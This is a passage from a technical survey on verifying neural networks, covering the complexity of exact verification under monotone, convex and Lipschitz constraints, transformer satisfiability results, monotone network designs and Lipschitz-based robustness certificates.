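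2. The feed-forward sublayer adds ReLU(hᵢ + b) to the spare coordinate. It needs only weights of 0 and 1 for this.
3. The next attention sublayer reads the spare coordinate with any sign and computes the sums for the next layer.

The toy network from the first section shows how this works. Its neurons are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the score for class B is their sum. Attention, which now contains the network's only negative weight, maps (x, 0, 0, 0) to (x, −x, 0, 0). The feed-forward sublayer then produces (x, −x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), whose last two coordinates add up to |x|, the required score for class B.

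The translation is short because it uses one transformer block per original layer and a vector with about twice as many coordinates as the widest original layer. A fast exact verifier for these transformers would therefore give a fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks. Exact verification is NP-hard even with one block, because attention can compute the differences xᵢ − xⱼ in the maximum cut network, and a monotone feed-forward sublayer can apply the ReLUs and add up the results.

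The constraint helps so little here because ReLU is already monotone. The difficulty comes from negative weights, which the construction moves into the unconstrained part of the network. If every layer is monotone, the construction has nowhere to move them, and verifying the network over a box of inputs becomes easy, as the next section explains. A ReLU network with one neuron per layer is easy to verify for a similar reason. Each layer either never decreases or never increases as its input grows, so the same is true of the whole network, and Bournez and colleagues note that verification then takes polynomial time.

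The argument covers the batch normalisation in the competition's ViT networks, because the designer can set it to leave its input unchanged. It doesn't directly cover layer normalisation.

### Lipschitz-bounded layers

A limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant doesn't help exact verification either, even if it applies to every layer. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let s₁, …, s_L be the norms of a ReLU network's matrices, leaving out any matrix that is all zeros. Now replace

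Wₗ by Wₗ/sₗ, and bₗ by bₗ/(s₁s₂…sₗ).

ReLU(z/s) equals ReLU(z)/s for any positive s, so the first hidden layer now produces its old values divided by s₁. The second layer multiplies these by W₂/s₂ and adds b₂/(s₁s₂), so its results are the old ones divided by s₁s₂. The same scaling carries through the later layers, so every final score is the old score divided by c = s₁s₂…s_L. Each matrix now has norm 1, and ReLU never increases distances, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

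Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so each margin is positive exactly where it was before. In the toy network, both matrices have norm √2, so c = 2 and the margin changes from 1.5 − |x| to 0.75 − |x|/2. Both versions are robust on the box from −1 to 1 and fail at x = 2. The undecided neurons also stay the same, since the limits l and u of each neuron's input keep their signs. If the last layer is unconstrained, it can multiply the scores by c, so the network computes exactly its original function.

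A Lipschitz bound can still provide a certificate when the margin is large compared with the bound, but rescaling the network to lower the bound shrinks the margin by the same factor. The product of the layer norms is only an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances. Froese and colleagues (2025) prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it is NP-hard with two.

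### Convex layers

For a convex network, it is easier to prove a lower bound on the output than an upper bound. Proving a lower bound requires finding the output's minimum over the box. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum, so standard convex optimisation algorithms can find it in polynomial time. Proving an upper bound requires finding the maximum, which lies at one of the box's 2^n corners, where n is the number of varying inputs.

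The maximum cut network shows that no search of the corners will always be fast, unless P = NP. The network computes a sum of terms |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which is convex because each term is convex. Maximising a sum of terms |aᵢ·x| over a box, where the aᵢ are fixed vectors, is therefore NP-hard, and one hidden layer is enough to compute such a sum.

Verifying robustness can require maximising a convex function, which is the hard direction. Suppose class A always scores k − 0.5 and class B scores g(x), where g is convex. A's margin over B is k − 0.5 − g(x), which stays positive only if the maximum of g is below k − 0.5. An unconstrained layer after convex ones can cause the same problem with a single weight of −1, because minimising −g means maximising g.

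Convexity does make some other exact problems easier. Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of a convex ReLU network can be computed in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

### Transformers with inputs of varying length

A transformer can also take inputs of different lengths, which may make exact verification impossible rather than just slow. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one sequence. The encoder here is a model that reads a whole sequence and returns a single number. Many properties reduce to this question, since a counterexample is a sequence that the model accepts but shouldn't.

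| Allowed inputs and arithmetic | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Length up to n, with n in unary | NP-complete |
| Length up to n, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols to write in unary but only ten in binary, so the binary version allows inputs exponentially longer than the problem's description. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can guess and then check in exponential time. Its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

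The undecidability proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must fill a triangle and match their neighbours. Each row of the triangle is one square longer than the last. The rows can represent successive steps of a computer program, so that a solution exists only if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The transformer reads a list of tiles. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares neighbouring tiles, and the fourth collects any errors.

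This construction relies on unusual parts. Attention uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. A small ReLU network processes each attention score, and each token's embedding includes its position i and the sum of the whole numbers up to i. The feed-forward parts also need negative weights, for example to test whether two numbers are equal. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover models with constrained feed-forward parts, and it left the question open for softmax.

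Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, settled the softmax case. They proved that the same question is undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about position. If all scores are equal, attention computes an average, which gives the frequency of each kind of token. For a number u between 0 and 1 and a number v that is either 0 or 1, the feed-forward part can multiply them using

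uv = ReLU(u + v − 1).

Averaging the result over all tokens multiplies u by another frequency. Repeating this and adding up the results with suitable coefficients can give any polynomial in the token counts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide in general whether such a transformer accepts any input.

The problem remains undecidable when the feed-forward sublayers are monotone, with every weight non-negative, and attention is unconstrained. The product formula has positive weights on u and v, and only its constant is negative. The final sum needs coefficients of both signs, but another attention sublayer can supply them through its value matrix. The modified model may therefore need more than two attention layers.

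Limited precision makes such questions decidable but not easy. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study models in which each token attends to exactly one other. They prove that deciding whether such a model accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory, even at fixed precision. Their transformers can implement counters so large that the length of the shortest accepted input is doubly exponential in the size of the model. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such counters, which would be a different constraint from the three considered here.

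For vision transformers that always receive the same number of patches, these results matter less and the one-token construction is more relevant. Verification with exact arithmetic is also difficult because softmax contains exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verification of networks with sigmoid activations, which also contain exponentials, is decidable if a long-standing question about real arithmetic with exponentials has a positive answer. Rounding to a few bits doesn't necessarily make verification easier, since verifying quantized ReLU networks is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits.

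### Fewer undecided neurons

The number of undecided neurons is a better guide to the running time of exact verification than whether some layers satisfy one of the three constraints. With k undecided neurons, a verifier solves at most 2^k linear programs, so the total time is polynomial if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

The actual number of cases can be much smaller, because settling one neuron may settle others. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with neurons ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. If the first neuron is off, x₁ is at most 0, so the second must be off too. They trained a program to choose which neuron to split next. The program reduced average verification time by 6% to 56% compared with existing rules, depending on the test and the rule.

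A designer can also train a network to have fewer undecided neurons. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues introduced ReLU stability training, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards a positive product l·u for each neuron. The product is positive exactly when both limits have the same sign. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from setting many weights to zero. Later certified training methods, including the IBP training in the previous section, can have a similar effect without a separate term.

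A network with stable neurons can still be nonlinear overall, because a neuron can be on throughout the box around one image and off throughout the box around another. But larger boxes make this harder, and pushing too many neurons to keep one sign can reduce accuracy.

### Useful certificates despite worst-case hardness

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 ReLUs, which could in principle produce 2^300 on/off combinations, but α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu instance in the competition.

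Exact verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are slightly perturbed. Soltanalian considers networks built from logical formulas and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant. For a formula with m clauses, the worst-case output is at least m/60 above or below the limit in the property, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem concerns networks constructed to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually like them.

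An incomplete verifier can avoid the hard cases by returning "unknown". Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any bound the verifier computes in polynomial time must be very loose on some networks. But a designer who chooses the architecture and the training method only needs a bound that is tight enough on the finished network, over the boxes that matter for its use.

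## What do monotone layers make easier to verify?

If every layer of a network is monotone, a verifier can find the exact range of any single output over a box of inputs by running the network twice. Verifying robustness requires comparing two outputs, which can still be as hard as it is for an ordinary network.

### Two corners of the box

A chain of monotone layers is itself a monotone function. Let l be the corner of the box where every input has its lowest value, and u the corner where every input has its highest. Every x in the box lies between them, so

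f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Both corners belong to the box, so the network's output reaches both limits and the bounds are exact. This holds for any number of inputs, layers or undecided neurons. If an output is known to fall as some input rises, the verifier swaps the two ends of that input's range.

Suppose a bank's network computes a risk score 3ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + x₁ from two inputs between 0 and 1. Raising either input never lowers the score. The score is 0 at (0, 0) and 7 at (1, 1), so its range is exactly 0 to 7. Evaluating the network at (1, 1) is enough to prove that the score never exceeds 7.

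IBP gives the same answer when all the weights are non-negative. Its lower limit for an affine layer is Wc + b − |W|r. Since |W| = W here, this equals W(c − r) + b = Wl + b. IBP's lower limits are therefore the neurons' values at l, and its upper limits are their values at u.

### When IBP is exact despite negative weights

In their study of certified training, Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP computes the smallest possible output box for every input box. In a network of two linear layers, each path from an input to an output runs through one hidden neuron and has two weights. Such a network is propagation invariant if and only if, for every input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign.

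For example, the matrices

W₁ = [[1, −1], [2, −3]], W₂ = [[1, 1], [−1, −2]]

satisfy the condition although half of their entries are negative. The two paths from x₂ to the first output have products −1 and −3, and the two from x₂ to the second output have products 1 and 6. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true output radii are 7 and 12, and IBP finds the same values. In the earlier example where IBP doubled the radius, the paths from x₂ to the first output had products 1 and −1.

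The sign condition also guarantees exact bounds when there is a ReLU between the layers. An output is largest when some hidden neurons are as high as possible and others are as low as possible, and the condition ensures that a single corner of the input box does both. The condition is no longer necessary on a particular box, because a neuron that stays off throughout the box outputs zero and can't loosen the bounds.

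This freedom to use negative weights is limited. If no weight is zero and W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix, Mao and colleagues show that a designer can choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs, because the first row and first column determine the rest. With d = 500, the designer can choose 999 of 250,000 signs. Such a network is a monotone network with the signs of some inputs and outputs reversed, since reversing them again would make every entry of W₂W₁ positive.

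### Why the verifier must know that a function is monotone

A function can be monotone without the standard relaxations being able to exploit it. With a single input there is no such problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that some ReLU network computes any given monotone function made of straight pieces in a way that makes IBP exact. The building block is a ramp that starts at x₀, rises with slope s and levels off at height β:

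β − ReLU(β − s·ReLU(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU sets values below 0 to 0, and the outer one caps values at β. The two minus signs cancel, so the product of the weights along the path is positive. The whole function is a sum of these ramps.

With two inputs, as noted earlier, no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) in a way that lets single-neuron relaxations bound it exactly on every box. The proof assumes that such a network exists. Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, the diagonal x = y passes through some small square in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that square, one can collapse the network step by step to a single ReLU without loosening the triangle relaxation. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). After rescaling, this is the earlier example, where the relaxation gives an upper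 bound of 1.5 although the true maximum is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Corner evaluation solves the same problem with two evaluations, max(0, 0) = 0 and max(1, 1) = 1. The relaxation does worse because it encloses one ReLU at a time and never uses the monotonicity of the whole function. That monotonicity can't be determined from the signs of the weights, since y + ReLU(x − y) contains a weight of −1. The verifier needs a separate proof of monotonicity and a rule that uses it. Here, the proof is that the slope in x is 0 or 1 and the slope in y is 1 minus that, so neither is ever negative.

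Mao and colleagues show that the multi-neuron relaxation that was exact for two numbers is also exact for any number of inputs between 0 and 1, if the network compares them two at a time. But it requires solving linear programs, while corner evaluation takes two runs of the network.

### Margins and unconstrained layers

Exact ranges for two scores don't give an exact range for their difference. Suppose the scores are y₁ = x and y₂ = 0.9x, with x between 1 and 2. The margin y₁ − y₂ is 0.1x, which is at least 0.1, so the first class always wins. The separate ranges are 1 to 2 for y₁ and 0.9 to 1.8 for y₂. The best lower bound on the margin from these ranges alone is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is too low to show that the first class always wins.

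In this case the verifier can do the subtraction first. The margin 0.1x is monotone, so its value at x = 1 proves the property. Usually, however, the difference of two monotone functions is not monotone. It can even encode the maximum cut problem from the previous section with no negative weights at all. Give each node of the graph an input between 0 and 1, and let

score of A = k − 0.5 + sum over all links i–j of 2ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1),
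score of B = sum over all links i–j of ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(2xⱼ − 1).

If every input is 0 or 1, the second sum minus the first counts the links between the two groups. A link with both ends at 1 contributes 2 − 2 = 0, and a link with one end at 1 contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Values in between can't raise the maximum, because moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the difference. Class A therefore wins on every input exactly when no cut has k or more links. The verifier can find the exact range of each score in two runs, but deciding whether A always beats B is NP-hard.

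Monotone layers therefore suit properties that limit one output, such as a ceiling on a risk score, and two-class decisions that compare one score with a threshold. A designer can also build the network so that A's score never falls and B's never rises as the inputs rise. The margin between the two scores is then monotone, so corner evaluation works again.

An unconstrained linear layer in the middle of a network causes the same problem as a margin. Suppose one monotone block produces x and 0.9x, a free layer subtracts them, and a second monotone block multiplies the result by 10. The output equals x, which ranges from 1 to 2, but IBP bounds the difference by −0.8 and 1.1, and therefore the output by −8 and 11. IBP is exact inside both blocks, but the interval it computes for the free layer includes values that never occur, and the second block makes that interval ten times wider.

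Back-substitution would fix this example, which contains no ReLU, but it can't fix every network with free layers between monotone ones, because verifying such networks exactly is NP-hard. Corner evaluation is unsafe here because it is unsound for functions that aren't monotone. In the toy network from the first section, class B's score is |x|, which equals 1 at both ends of the box from −1 to 1. A verifier that checked only the ends would miss the score of 0 at x = 0.

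### Building monotone networks

The simplest way to build a monotone network is to replace each weight with its absolute value or square and use activation functions that never decrease. With ReLU, however, this gives only convex functions, because combining convex functions that never decrease produces another such function. The network could not represent a risk that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

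ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't compute every monotone function, even if the function is convex. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that raising the inputs of such a network can never lower any of its slopes. The function max(x, y) lacks this property, since its slope in x falls from 1 at (0.5, 0.2) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), where both inputs are higher. However large these networks are, their average error in approximating max(x, y) over the unit square always exceeds some fixed positive amount. Bakaev and colleagues also construct, for every n, a function of n inputs that such networks can compute only with n hidden layers, while ordinary ReLU networks need at most two.

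Designers long avoided the problem by using activations that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. According to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), four layers with non-negative weights and step-shaped activations are enough to approximate any monotone function, although they can require many more neurons than an unrestricted network. Sigmoids also make training harder, because their gradients almost vanish where they are flat.

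Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found a repair that keeps ReLU. They alternate it with its reflection, −ReLU(−z), which is flat for positive z instead of negative z. Neither function levels off on both sides, but one applied after the other gives a ramp with two flat ends, like the ramp above. They prove that four layers can then match any monotone function at any finite set of points:

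1. The first layer marks which side of various planes a point lies on.
2. The second layer combines these half-spaces into regions.
3. The third layer uses the regions to mark where the function has reached each successive height.
4. The last layer adds up the rises in height.

Making all the weights non-positive and using plain ReLU everywhere has the same effect in a network with an even number of layers. In practice, Sartor and colleagues leave the weights free and compute

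W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of W, and W⁻ only the negative ones. The second term multiplies something that falls as x rises by negative weights, so it never falls either. IBP is exact for this layer too, because both terms reach their lowest values at the same corner. This doesn't contradict the theorem about max(x, y), which rules out computing the function exactly but not approximating it.

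Two other designs guarantee monotonicity, but you can't tell this from their weights. A deep lattice network combines lookup tables that store values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. A table is monotone if its stored values never decrease as an input increases. A monotone Lipschitz network starts with a function g whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ, then adds λ times each input that should be monotone, so the slopes for those inputs lie between 0 and 2λ. Since g can contain negative weights, IBP may give loose bounds, but corner evaluation still gives exact ones if the whole network is monotone.

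Sartor and colleagues compared these designs on standard tabular datasets. The task in COMPAS is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, in Loan Defaulter whether a loan will go unpaid, and in Blog Feedback how many comments a blog post will receive.

| Design | COMPAS accuracy | Loan Defaulter accuracy | Blog Feedback error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 |
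| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 |
| Monotone Lipschitz network | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 |
| Ordinary network, certified after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.159 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the comparison has no unconstrained network, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity. The tasks also suit monotone networks, because each has a few inputs that should push the prediction in a known direction, such as a defendant's number of prior convictions. An image classifier has no such inputs, because making a pixel brighter doesn't in general make a picture more like a cat.

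### Certifying monotonicity after training

A designer can instead train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone, but in the worst case this is as hard as proving robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof. From any logical formula of a standard type, one can quickly build a ReLU network g that is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and otherwise reaches 1 somewhere. A second network takes an extra input t between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(g(z) − t). If the formula has no solution, the output is always 0, so it is monotone (never decreasing) in t. If the formula has a solution, g(z) = 1 for some z, and raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output there. Checking monotonicity in t therefore settles whether the formula has a solution.

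Checking whether a network is monotone is practical for small networks. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, penalise negative slopes during training and then search for the smallest slope anywhere in the input domain. They write this search as a mixed integer linear program, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU is on. If the smallest slope is not negative, the network is monotone. Otherwise, they make the penalty ten times larger and train again.

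For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into pairs and require each pair to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, but it keeps the programs small. Checking a pair with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds. They consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 integer variables, although a solver that stops early may still return a lower bound good enough to prove monotonicity.

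A simple check of signs would have rejected the certified networks. In one network, the weights along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product. Attempting to prove monotonicity also revealed errors that a simple test missed. One COMPAS network looked monotone when Liu and colleagues varied each relevant feature of a defendant's record on its own, but it was not monotone when several features changed together.

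*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an alternative that goes through the network's linear pieces one by one and checks the signs of the slopes on each. This method takes longer as the number of pieces grows, but it shows where monotonicity fails.

The computation needed to certify monotonicity is easier to accept because the designer does it only once. Ordinary robustness verification must be repeated for each new input box, whereas a monotonicity certificate covers the whole domain. After that, finding the range of an output over any box takes two runs of the network.

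Liu and colleagues also constrained just part of an image classifier that had to tell two handwritten digits apart. Ordinary convolutional layers fed two neurons, one for each digit. The part after those neurons had to be monotone, so that raising one neuron favoured its digit over the other. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, and the network resisted PGD attacks better than one without the constraint. But the convolutional layers were unconstrained, and the experiment measured neither certified accuracy nor the time a verifier would need.

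### Partly monotone networks and mixed monotonicity

Most of these networks are monotone in only some of their inputs, so corner evaluation reduces the verification problem without fully solving it. To find the lowest output, the verifier sets each monotone input to its lowest value and searches over the others. A COMPAS network has 13 inputs, four of them monotone, which leaves nine to search over. With one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the upper limit on the number of linear pieces falls from the order of 50¹³ to 50⁹. Blog Feedback has only eight monotone inputs out of 276, so the reduction there is slight.

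A verifier can also use monotonicity to bound a function that isn't monotone. Suppose d(x, y) never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals f(x) when y = x. Researchers call f mixed monotone and d its decomposition function. For every x in the box from l to u,

d(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ d(u, l),

because replacing the first x in d(x, x) by l, and the second by u, can only lower the value. For the function x₁ − x₂, for example, d takes x₁ from its first argument and x₂ from its second.

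Running interval bound propagation (IBP) on any ReLU network is equivalent to running a monotone network with twice as many neurons, whose inputs are u and −l, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the original input x. This is because a layer's upper limit, W⁺u + W⁻l + b, never falls as u rises and never rises as l rises, even when the layer has weights of both signs. The larger network's output is exact at the corner (u, −l), but the network treats u and l as separate inputs and so does not require both copies of x to agree.

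Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, uses bounds on the slopes instead. These bounds show whether the output mostly rises or mostly falls as each input increases. The method evaluates the network at the two corners of the input region where the output would be lowest and highest if it never changed direction, then widens that range to allow for slopes of the opposite sign. For example, if a function f of one input has slopes between −0.2 and 1 on an interval [l, u] of width 2, the allowance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so f lies between f(l) − 0.4 and f(u) + 0.4.

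If no slope has the wrong sign, the allowance is zero and the bounds are exact. For example, slope bounds of 0 and 1 give the exact range of max(x, y) on the unit square, which the triangle relaxation does not. If the signs are uncertain, the bounds can be looser than IBP's. For |x| on the box from −1 to 1, the slopes range from −1 to 1 and the method gives −1 to 3, compared with 0 to 2 for IBP and a true range of 0 to 1. Splitting the box at 0 fixes the sign on each half, which makes the bounds exact on both.

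Slope bounds also become looser with depth, because the method computes them by multiplying intervals layer by layer. Applying the method to one layer at a time keeps the slopes tight but loses the dependence between neurons. Meyer therefore applies it to every run of consecutive layers (L(L + 1)/2 runs in a network with L layers) and keeps the overlap of the results. The method works with any activation function whose slope is bounded, including non-monotone ones such as SiLU.

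Control engineers use mixed monotonicity to verify machines steered by neural networks. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) uses it to bound all the states that the machine can reach. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains the calculation, in which a system with twice as many variables tracks the lower and upper limits of the machine's state. One path of this larger system bounds every path of the original. CROWN bounds the network's output. The decomposition function here describes the machine's motion, so the network doesn't have to be monotone.

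## What do Lipschitz-constrained layers make easier to verify?

If a network's scores can't change faster than a known rate, a positive margin between the top two scores at one input guarantees the same decision for every input close enough to it. A verifier can calculate how close from a single run of the network. This certificate proves robustness directly because it compares two scores, whereas evaluating a monotone network at the corners of an input region bounds only one score at a time. But the rate has to hold for the whole network, and one unconstrained layer can make the certificate useless.

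### From a margin to a certified radius

Lipschitz certificates usually measure an input change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. The inputs within a given distance of an image then form a ball instead of a box. If a network's score vector has Lipschitz constant L for this distance, moving the input by r moves the score vector by at most Lr.

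If the correct score changes by a and a rival's by b, the margin changes by a − b, and

|a − b| ≤ √2·√(a² + b²) ≤ √2·Lr.

The worst case is that one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. A margin of m therefore stays positive for every input change shorter than

m/(√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this formula for neural network classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For example, if the scores are 4, 2.5 and 1, the smallest margin is 1.5, so the certified radius is about 1.06 if L = 1 and about 0.106 if L = 10.

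A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. In one example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to reach the decision boundary, so the margin must have fallen at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. A network with a constant of 1 had a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, but that was enough to certify that no change smaller than 0.24 would alter its prediction.

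### Why the constants multiply, and why the product is loose

If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. The Lipschitz constant of an affine layer is the norm of its weight matrix, and that of ReLU is 1, so the product of the matrix norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. A verifier can calculate this product once and use it for every input, however many neurons are undecided.

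The product rule can be exact where IBP is not. In the earlier example where IBP doubled the true radius, both matrices have norm √2. Their product is 2, which is exact because the two layers together double every input.

On other networks, the product of the layers' norms is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each matrix has norm 2, so the product is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million. IBP is exact here because no weight is negative.

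The toy network from the first section shows how much the choice of bound matters. At x = 0, its margin is 1.5, and its decision stays the same up to a distance of 1.5.

| Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Product of both matrix norms, 2 | 0.53 |
| First matrix norm times the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights, 2 | 0.75 |
| IBP | 0.75 |
| Exact constant of the score vector, 1 | 1.06 |
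| Exact constant of the margin, 1 | 1.5 |

The second and last rows bound the margin directly, so they don't need the factor of √2. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the second row's bound in their experiments.

They also estimated where the looseness comes from in a small trained network. Their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, which was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near a typical image. A search can miss steeper slopes, but these estimates suggest that most of the looseness came from combining the layers.

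### Tighter bounds on the constant

The exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman proved this for Euclidean distance in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), and Froese and colleagues extended the result to all the standard norms. Jordan (2020) reports in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that, for two of these norms, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

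A polynomial-time bound can still be much tighter than the product on a particular network. The best known is LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab et al., 2019). When a ReLU's input changes by d, its output changes by some v between 0 and d, inclusive, so v(d − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative multiplier, adds the results, and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices.

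In the toy network, suppose x changes by d and the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) change by v₁ and v₂. Class B's score then changes by v₁ + v₂. With a weight of 2 on each inequality,

d² − (v₁ + v₂)² = (d − v₁ + v₂)² + 2v₁(d − v₁) + 2v₂(−d − v₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so the score never changes by more than x does. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant, 1, while the product of the norms gives 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the method also works for other activation functions whose slopes stay between two known limits.

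On networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bounds almost matched the true constants. Their method is hard to scale because the matrix in its semidefinite program has a row for every neuron. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing precision. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses random subspaces during training and reports reducing the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally scale much worse than multiplying norms.

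### One unconstrained block

If constrained layers with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₃ surround an unconstrained block, the constant of the whole network is at most L₁L₂L₃, where L₂ is the smallest constant that the verifier can prove for the block. If L₁ = L₃ = 1 and L₂ = 1,000, a margin of 1.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.001. If L₂ is infinite, as it is for standard attention, the formula gives no certified radius. A very small L₃ doesn't help, because it shrinks the margins by at least as much as it shrinks the bound.

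The constrained layers still reduce the work, because the verifier can use a slow method such as LipSDP on the unconstrained block alone and multiply the result by the constrained layers' known Lipschitz constants.

When the global Lipschitz constant, which holds for all inputs, is too large, a local constant that holds only for inputs in a given region can help. For example, the product ab has no finite global constant, because its slope in a is b, which can be arbitrarily large. If a and b both stay between −1 and 1, the local constant is √2. If they range from −10 to 10, it is about 14.

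The verifier can therefore compute a box that contains every value the free block could receive, and then bound the block's Lipschitz constant on that box. In the example, a box ten times too wide makes that bound ten times too large. The certificate holds only for the input region that the verifier used to compute the box, so if that region has radius 0.1 and the formula gives 0.3, the certified radius is 0.1.

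A box can also lower the constant of a block of ReLU layers. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses IBP to find neurons that output zero for every input near a given image. The verifier can delete these neurons' rows from one weight matrix and their columns from the next, which never increases either matrix's norm. For example, a layer with neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(10x₂ − 20) has a global constant of 10. If x₂ stays between −1 and 1, the second neuron always outputs zero, and the constant falls to 1.

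Huang and colleagues trained networks to make more neurons constant, partly by capping each ReLU at a learned maximum. They could then delete more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

IBP may be a poor way to get the box, even if every layer before the free block is Lipschitz-bounded. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean distances, but it can make IBP's boxes wider. If every entry of a 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix is 1/8 or −1/8, IBP makes each side of the box eight times longer. For a small ball of inputs, the box after ten such layers is about a billion times wider than it needs to be.

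The Lipschitz constant gives a much tighter box here. If the layers before the free block have a combined constant of 1 and the input moves by at most r, no coordinate of the block's input can move by more than r. A verifier can also intersect the Lipschitz ball with the IBP box. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier training method, box constrained propagation, that does this.

### Residual connections

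A residual connection computes x + f(x), and the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If f has a constant of 1, the result can have a constant of 2, as it does when f(x) = x. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual sublayers. If each f has a constant of 1, multiplying the sublayer bounds gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for the whole stack. With a margin of 1.5, the certified radius would be about 0.00000006.

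One remedy is to replace the sum with a weighted average,

(1 − α)x + αf(x),

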